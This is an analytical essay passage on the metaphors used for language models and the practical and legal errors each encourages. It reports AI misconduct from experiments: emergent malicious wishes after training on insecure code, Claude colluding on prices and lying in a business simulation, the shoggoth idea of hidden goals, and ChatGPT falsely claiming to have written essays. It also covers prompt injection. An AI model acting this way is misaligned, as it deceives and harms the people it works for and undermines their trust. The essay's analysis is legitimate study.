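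Kelly also points out that this kind of compression loses the link between a statement and the evidence for it. A historian who cites the 1891 census has normally consulted it. A model can write the same citation because such citations are common in similar passages, whether or not the census supports the claim. Chiang's blurry JPEG also accounts for invented details, but Kelly's version is more specific about references, and it implies that better prediction alone will not fix the problem. When a model searches for the document and reads it, the link comes from the search.

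Kelly acknowledges that the proposal is unfinished as a theory. It explains little about how circuits combine into general abilities or why some of them, such as induction heads, form abruptly. Ashby's law also sets only a minimum requirement. It implies that a good predictor must have rich internal representations, but not which ones. For example, some of the networks that predicted planetary orbits seemed to calculate forces and others seemed to fit ellipses, and "representational compression" describes both equally well. Researchers therefore still have to examine a particular model's internals to find out what it has learned.

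### An evolved organism

Evolution is another comparison for how a simple training goal can produce a complicated model. Lindsey and colleagues called their study a "biology" because living things are also complicated products of a process with simple basic principles.

The comparison with biology makes the untidiness of models less surprising. A programmer would write one way to find the capital of the state containing Dallas, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have two. Biologists are used to backup systems and parts that do several jobs, because nobody designed the bodies they study. They are also used to learning from individual cases before they have a general theory. Lindsey and colleagues compare their tools to a microscope, and disabling a feature to see what goes wrong resembles knocking out a gene.

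Lindsey and colleagues are more cautious about comparing features to cells. They suggest that features might be the building blocks of a model's computation, as cells are of organisms, but warn readers not to take this too literally. Biologists can define a cell, but the definition of a feature is still fuzzy and changes as the tools improve. Two biologists examining the same tissue would also expect to find the same cells, whereas Kelly cites a 2025 finding that running the same kind of analysis twice on one model produces sets of features that only partly overlap.

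Training is also a poor match for evolution. Evolution works through random variation among many individuals, some of which leave more offspring, whereas training usually changes a single network in a calculated direction. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), two of whom had earlier helped make the biological comparison, write that training is "quite unlike biological evolution". But they also expect post-training to reuse what pretraining has built, and they illustrate this with an example from evolution. Vertebrates as different as bats and whales have forelimbs built from the same set of bones, because evolution adapted an existing structure instead of starting again. The two statements are compatible because processes that work differently can both favour reuse.

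The word "organism" can also suggest that a model must want to survive. Every living thing descends from ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, but ordinary pretraining does not select models for staying switched on. Discussing the idea that AI is a new species, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues on his blog, Windows on Theory, that intelligence and the pursuit of goals evolved together in humans but need not go together in machines. He is sure that somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he doubts that most strong AI systems will be like that.

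### An author and a character

So far, "the model" has meant the network, but people who use a chatbot are more likely to think of whoever seems to be answering them. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer called janus proposed that the network is a simulator and the speakers in its text are what it simulates. The laws of physics apply to both people and rocks without having anyone's wishes. Similarly, a network can produce a cheerful character and a bitter one without being either. Murray Shanahan and others developed a similar view of chatbots as role-players in 2023.

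Here, "simulator" means that the simulation takes place in the text. Each new token becomes part of the situation from which the next one follows, so a character can develop over many pages. The term does not mean that the network contains a copy of the world and runs it forward.

Marks and colleagues, all at Anthropic, applied this idea to training. They argue that to predict novels, interviews and online arguments, a network has to represent many kinds of speaker and what they are likely to want or believe. Post-training, they say, then mostly selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. On this view, talking to Claude is a bit like talking to a character written by the network.

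An author and a character can differ in what they know. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Likewise, when a chatbot makes a mistake, the network may be producing a character who is wrong, or it may lack the correct information. The distinction also fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59. The Assistant character described carrying the 1, as a person in its position probably would, but the network had done the sum in another way.

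The best evidence for this view comes from experiments in which training a model on one task changed its behaviour on others. Models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world, though the code contained no such wishes. According to Marks and colleagues, the training changes what kind of character the Assistant is likely to be, and someone who secretly puts security holes into other people's software may well be malicious. If so, the effect should depend on what the code implies about the character. Consistent with this, when experimenters kept the same code but changed the requests to ask for insecure code explicitly, the models did not become broadly malicious, presumably because the code was now evidence only that the Assistant follows instructions.

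Comparing the models to statistics or to computer programs doesn't make that result easy to predict, because the models learned to write the same text in both cases. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on many descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German, but on no examples of it doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

Some evidence from inside models supports this too. In versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious after narrow training, researchers found a "toxic persona" feature that is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature made the malicious behaviour more or less common.

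### Is there anyone behind the character?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. One end is the popular picture of the network as a "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, wearing a friendly mask. The network would have goals of its own and only pretend to be the Assistant. At the other end, the network would be like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own, so any goals would belong to the character. In between, the network might have a simple mechanism for switching characters, for example to whichever one keeps the user talking.

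Some observations count against a strong version of the shoggoth comparison. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers that normally surround a chat, it treated them as part of a data file and continued it. The model behaved like a simple text predictor and showed no sign of a hidden agenda.

Another test is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the operating system comparison. The prompt was a message from a user who would set an easy dice problem if a coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message ended just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 variants, while the network from before post-training usually gave each side about an even chance. The Assistant's preferences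 affected how the model completed the user's message, even though the Assistant wasn't the one speaking.

Goal-directed behaviour can arise without any characters to imitate. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning, without seeing any human games. The more of a language model's training consists of reinforcement learning, the less its behaviour may resemble that of any character in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues accept this possibility. Their impression is that the Assistant was no worse a guide to the model's behaviour after developers greatly expanded post-training in 2025, but they report no measurements of this.

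Marks and colleagues also explain some contrary evidence in a way that makes their view hard to refute. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct and apologised. Few people would do that. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a sensible assistant and failed, as an actor might when given contradictory directions. That may be right, but if their view can explain both human-like and strange behaviour, no single conversation can count against it. The experiment with the reworded coding requests is more convincing because their view implies which change in wording should matter.

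### A library, a market or an agent

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the people whose work a language model draws on, whereas the comparisons so far focus on what is inside the model or its output. It compares language models to writing, libraries and print, which give people access to what others have recorded, and to markets and bureaucracies, which reorganise that information on a large scale. The price of wheat, for example, condenses what thousands of farmers and bakers know into one number. It leaves out nearly everything, but buyers can act on it without understanding farming. Similarly, a language model produces an incomplete but useful summary of what many people have written, and lets users rearrange it, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language.

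This comparison shows how much a language model depends on the work of many people, which comparisons with a brain or a program tend to hide. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is relying on thousands of earlier applicants, on the people who put their letters online and on the workers who rated the model's answers. Without text to train on, even a better algorithm would have been no help. The comparison also suggests questions from history, such as whether a new way of distributing knowledge makes a culture more uniform and who earns money from it.

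Farrell and colleagues go further, though, and deny that these models are intelligent agents at all, partly because, they say, models invent things for lack of any conception of truth and falsity. That claim is too strong. Kelly cites experiments in which researchers found a direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. The same direction worked across different subjects, and moving the activity along it changed how often the model made true statements. Models therefore have some information about what is true, though they may often fail to use it.

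Melanie Mitchell, reviewing a book on AI for the TLS (2025), uses the Library of Congress to illustrate the disagreement. It would be strange to claim that the library knows more than any living person, yet people readily say this of language models. She adds that the choice of comparison can matter in court, because a library that hosts illegal copies infringes copyright, while a mind that reads a book and thinks about it does not. Llama 3.1 70B doesn't fit either comparison well, since it can reproduce much of a Harry Potter book and also write pages that don't appear in any book.

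The library comparison is weakest for models that carry out tasks. In a simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise its profits. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations to cut its costs. A library catalogue does not negotiate or make agreements. The market comparison also fits poorly here, because the model acted as one trader and not as a whole market.

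In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still reject the idea that large models are becoming agents with motives of their own. They could point out that the experimenters, not the model, chose profit as the goal, but a sales manager whose employer sets the target is still an agent. Claude also chose collusion as a means to that goal without being told to. Farrell and colleagues describe an agent as something that, among other things, acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world and designs new goals. A coding agent that reads an error message and changes its plan does the first two, at least while the task lasts. The evidence that it designs new goals is weaker, because a user or developer usually sets the overall goal.

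It seems better to drop the denial and keep the rest. A model can depend on the recorded work of millions of people, as a library does, and still act for somebody, as an employee does. Barak makes a similar objection on the blog Windows on Theory. He finds the comparison with markets and bureaucracies interesting but points out that it does not cover people using a chatbot as a tutor or programming assistant.

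### The case against metaphors

Barak is suspicious of nearly all such comparisons, especially in articles claiming that AI is nothing new because it is "just like" something else. He gives the word "computer" as a cautionary example. From the 1700s it meant a person who did calculations for a living, and NASA still employed such people in the 1960s. The machine was named after the job it replaced, but replacing those workers was a tiny part of its effect on the world.

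A comparison can also be accurate about something that matters little. If models are parrots, a better model is one that predicts text better. Barak calculates from published figures that GPT-3 gave the correct next token a probability of roughly 14% with 13 billion weights and about 17.7% with 175 billion. The larger model was only slightly better at prediction, but it answered 94.2% of three-digit subtraction problems correctly, compared with 9.2% for the smaller one.

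Other comparisons are so vague that they fit anything. Barak jokes that the shoggoth is the perfect metaphor for AI because no one knows what a shoggoth is, so everybody can agree with it.

Barak does not want to abolish metaphors, and he himself compares training to human learning. That comparison suggests that models, like pupils, should learn better when easy material comes before harder material. As of 2023, Barak had not seen this demonstrated convincingly, but the metaphor was still useful because it led to a prediction that researchers could test.

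He advises replacing "AI is like X" with "this aspect of AI is like X". The table applies this advice to the four aspects from the first section: the training goal, the code, the computation that the trained weights perform, and the behaviour a user sees.

| Comparison | Aspect it mainly describes | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics | Training goal | Fitting probabilities to text |
| Computer program | Code | Fixed instructions that run the network |
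| Brain | Trained computation | Learned features that serve many tasks |
| Emergent circuits | Trained computation | Sub-networks that carry out particular tasks |
| Representational compression | Training goal and trained computation | Why predicting text favours general features |
| Evolved organism | Trained computation | Complicated mechanisms that nobody planned |
| Simulator or role-player | Behaviour | A character with fairly consistent traits |
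| Cultural technology | Behaviour | Reuse of what other people have written |

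## What practical errors follow from each analogy?

An analogy that accurately describes one aspect of a model can still cause mistakes when people use it to predict another. These mistakes matter because analogies affect how people judge a system, even when the system stays the same.

### One assistant, several descriptions

Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 140 people plan a trip with a chatbot. The chatbot was really one of five hired customer-support workers, who did not know how the experimenters had described it. The experimenters compared it to a toddler or an inexperienced teenager for some participants, and to a trained professional or a shrewd travel executive for others. A control group got no description. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5:

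| Description | Usability expected beforehand | Usability afterwards | Willingness to keep using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler or teenager | 2.41 | 4.02 | 4.25 |
| Professional or executive | 3.10 | 3.58 | 3.42 |

People who expected little were pleasantly surprised, while those who expected an expert were less forgiving when the assistant couldn't answer something. Khadpe and colleagues found no significant differences in the kinds of words used in the chats, so the descriptions of the assistant probably caused the difference in its ratings.

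Another 80 people only read the descriptions. They were more willing to try an assistant that sounded competent (2.95 compared with 1.5). A company that calls its product an expert may therefore attract more users but also disappoint more of them. The sessions were short, so they don't show whether the effect would last through months of use.

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected 11,790 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. The share of human-like comparisons rose by 34% over the period. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common.

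In the survey, people who compared AI to a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and the few who called it a thief trusted it less. However, the type of comparison explained only 3% of the variation in trust beyond the 12% explained by people's background, their use of AI and the date. The survey also can't show which came first, since people who already trust AI may choose more flattering comparisons.

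In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested cause and effect by randomly assigning 470 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch nothing. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the companion video rated models 2.76 on average for mental capacities such as having intentions, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But trust in the models' answers was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

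In a second experiment, 604 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of an AI's answers, half of which contradicted themselves. Every group agreed with the AI about three quarters of the time. The machine video made people somewhat more careful. Those who watched it accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. So comparing AI to humans doesn't simply make people more gullible, and calling it a "tool" can also encourage too much trust.

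In *The metaphors of artificial intelligence*, an essay in *Science*, Mitchell (2024) argues that metaphors for AI systems influence how people use them, how researchers study them and how the law treats them. She quotes the neural network pioneer Terrence Sejnowski, who felt "as if a space alien suddenly appeared", and another writer who says that for now metaphors are all we have. This second view is less true than it was in 2024, because researchers can now test some claims about how a model works by intervening on its internals, but most users, editors and judges still depend on comparisons.

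### Programs: instructions and patches

People who think of a model as a program may expect it to follow its developer's instructions and treat everything else as data. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explained why this is a mistake by contrasting language models with databases. A programmer can send a database a command separately from the values a user typed in, so the database never treats those values as commands. A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, without this separation.

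The centre therefore warned that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the harm a model can do if it follows injected instructions. For example, a tool that summarises emails doesn't need permission to send or delete them. Ordinary software outside the model can enforce that limit, whatever the model writes. The program analogy is a good guide to this outer software, which is one reason to put important restrictions there and not in the prompt.

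The same expectation of control comes up in disputes over who owns AI-generated pictures. Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases* describes a user who told the US Copyright Office that the image generator Midjourney was merely her assistive tool. The office refused to protect the individual images because Midjourney's output is unpredictable, so she had not controlled the result. A Beijing court took the opposite view in 2023, reasoning that people who use such systems are still using tools to create. The question is how much of the picture the prompt determined. That can differ from one picture to the next, so neither view follows from the fact that the generator is software.

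Another mistake is to expect that engineers can find a fault in one place and patch it. In GEMA v OpenAI, a case about song lyrics, a Munich court acknowledged that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* suggests that developers may have to combine output filters with internal guidelines, licences and retraining of later versions. A filter can stop the lyrics from reaching users but doesn't remove them from the weights.

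Fine-tuning does change the weights, but its effects can spread beyond the fault it was meant to correct. In the experiments with insecure code, training on one narrow task made models express malicious wishes in unrelated conversations. A programmer who corrects how an app displays dates doesn't normally have to check for such unrelated changes. Lin warns that people who see fine-tuning as a removable filter will assume that it has no drawbacks and can be undone. He recommends checking afterward whether the model has lost abilities or changed its values.

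### Statistics: "it can't do anything new"

The statistics analogy tends to make people underestimate models, because they assume that a model can't learn anything its training text doesn't spell out. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the objects on it, because he believed no text explained this. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, released later that year, could answer questions of this kind correctly.

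The prediction failed because a model can learn that objects move with whatever supports them without reading a sentence that says so. Many ordinary descriptions imply it, such as one of a waiter carrying glasses on a tray. Later models may also have read discussions of LeCun's example, but that can't explain why they handle versions with other objects. He could still be right that text is a poor source of other knowledge about the physical world, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

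Some institutions have written similar limits into their rules. According to Lin, the policies of the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science stated on 1 April 2026 that these systems "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". The following month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

If a publisher replies that the model's thinking was creative but not human, the policy doesn't help an editor judge what a model may have contributed to a manuscript. An editor who took the policy to mean that models can't have original ideas might check the references for invented sources but never ask whether the main argument came from a model. Lin suggests asking instead which tasks the policy covers and how reliably a particular system performs them.

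The belief that models only recombine text can also make people look for the wrong kind of plagiarism. Both publishers warn authors that a model may reproduce long passages from its sources. Lin thinks uncredited paraphrase, or borrowing the structure of someone's argument, is more common. Software that searches for matching passages would often miss both.

### Brains: confessions and exams

In May 2023 a teacher at Texas A&M University pasted several students' work into ChatGPT and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. ChatGPT said that it had, and the teacher failed the students. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) points out that ChatGPT also claimed to have written passages from *Crime and Punishment*. ChatGPT had no access to its past output and no method for recognising machine-written text.

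The teacher's question would have been reasonable to ask a person, who can usually remember writing an essay. A model's account of its own reasoning can also be unreliable, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying the 1 showed. Redoing the sum or looking up the source is a better way to check an answer than asking the model whether it is sure.

The brain analogy also encourages people to expect human patterns of strength and weakness. A person who can solve olympiad problems can almost certainly count to 29, so an exam for people doesn't need to test both. That assumption is unsafe with a model. GPT-4, for example, had trouble with lists of 29 letters. *Jagged Intelligence*, another essay by Mitchell, in The Yale Review, is named after a common term for this unevenness, though it also lists achievements such as gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

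People can overestimate or underestimate a model when they judge it by its performance on a different task. A hospital that relied on a model's score on a medical exam might not test whether it copies a dose correctly from one form to another. Someone who saw a model miscount letters might conclude that it couldn't help with a proof. The remedy for both errors is to test the model on the work it will do, including the parts that seem too easy to test.

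### Copy or learner?

Courts have already faced the choice that Mitchell described between a library and a mind, as a choice between a copy and a learner. Engineers' terms can mislead lawyers here. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, explain that "learn" and "memorise" are technical terms in machine learning. An actor memorises a script on purpose, whereas training has no such purpose and processes the passages that a model ends up memorising in the same way as all the others.

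The learner comparison was most influential in Bartz v Anthropic, which a federal court in California decided in June 2025. Authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books without permission. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, an American exception to copyright that depends on four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. Smit (2026), in *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, shows that the comparison supported Alsup's reasoning on both factors. When assessing the purpose, Alsup likened the model to a reader who wants to become a writer. When assessing the market effect, he wrote that the authors might as well complain about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

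The authors' own lawyer had introduced the comparison, arguing that if authors could control the use of their books to teach people, they could control this use too. Alsup replied that nobody could expect readers to pay each time they remembered a book. But he also assumed, for the purposes of his ruling, that the trained models contained compressed copies of the books, so he did not entirely choose "learner" over "copy". The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies.

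He also held that the training did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library. That part of the case led to a $1.5 billion settlement, so no appeal court ruled on the comparison with schoolchildren.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison in Kadrey v Meta, a similar case before the same court. He reasoned that a child who learns to write doesn't become a product that anyone can use to produce countless competing books quickly. For this reason, he thought training without permission would often be unlawful. Yet Meta won, because the authors who sued had not shown enough harm to the market for their books. The judges' disagreement therefore matters more for what authors can argue in future cases than it did for who won on training.

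Smit objects that Alsup's conclusion can't be valid because models do not literally learn. But a court can treat two things alike if they are similar in the respect that matters to the law, even if they differ in others. Chhabria's objection is stronger because it identifies a relevant difference in how much competition people and models can create. Some law professors in the same case used the comparison against Meta. They argued that people who learn from books have no general right to copy them without paying, so a company that trains a model for the same purpose shouldn't have one either.

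In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a trained model is itself a copy. Getty Images v Stability AI, decided in London, was about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, since its weights resulted from patterns learned in training and did not store the photographs.

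That decision depended little on the word "learned". Wolters Kluwer notes that Getty did not, in the end, argue that any particular photograph was inside the model, so the judge did not have to decide whether a memorised photograph would count as a copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal.

In GEMA v OpenAI, decided a week after the Getty case, the claimant did identify particular works. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich court held that both the output and the memorised lyrics in the model's weights were unlawful copies. OpenAI has compared its models to a person who has read a book and set it down, but the court did not accept that the models contained only what they had learned.

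Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the tokens of memorised text often had probabilities close to 100%. At 99% per token, a model's chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is far higher than the 0.5% it would have at 90%:

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

It is hard to describe such a model as having learned only the general style of a song.

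OpenAI also relied on a European exception that lets companies copy works to analyse them. The court replied that lyrics that remain in a finished model no longer serve any analysis. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before Munich's higher regional court. The European Audiovisual Observatory adds that the first ruling covers only those nine lyrics, and that it refers to a Hungarian case in which the EU's Court of Justice was to consider related questions.

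The London and Munich rulings, which The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents as a sharp contrast, reached different outcomes on different questions. The London judge considered whether a model is a copy merely because its developer trained it on protected works, and the Munich court considered whether it contains copies of nine particular texts. A court could answer no to the first question and yes to the second about the same model. "Copy" would be a fair description of what Llama 3.1 70B kept from the first Harry Potter book, but not of what it kept from *Sandman Slim*.
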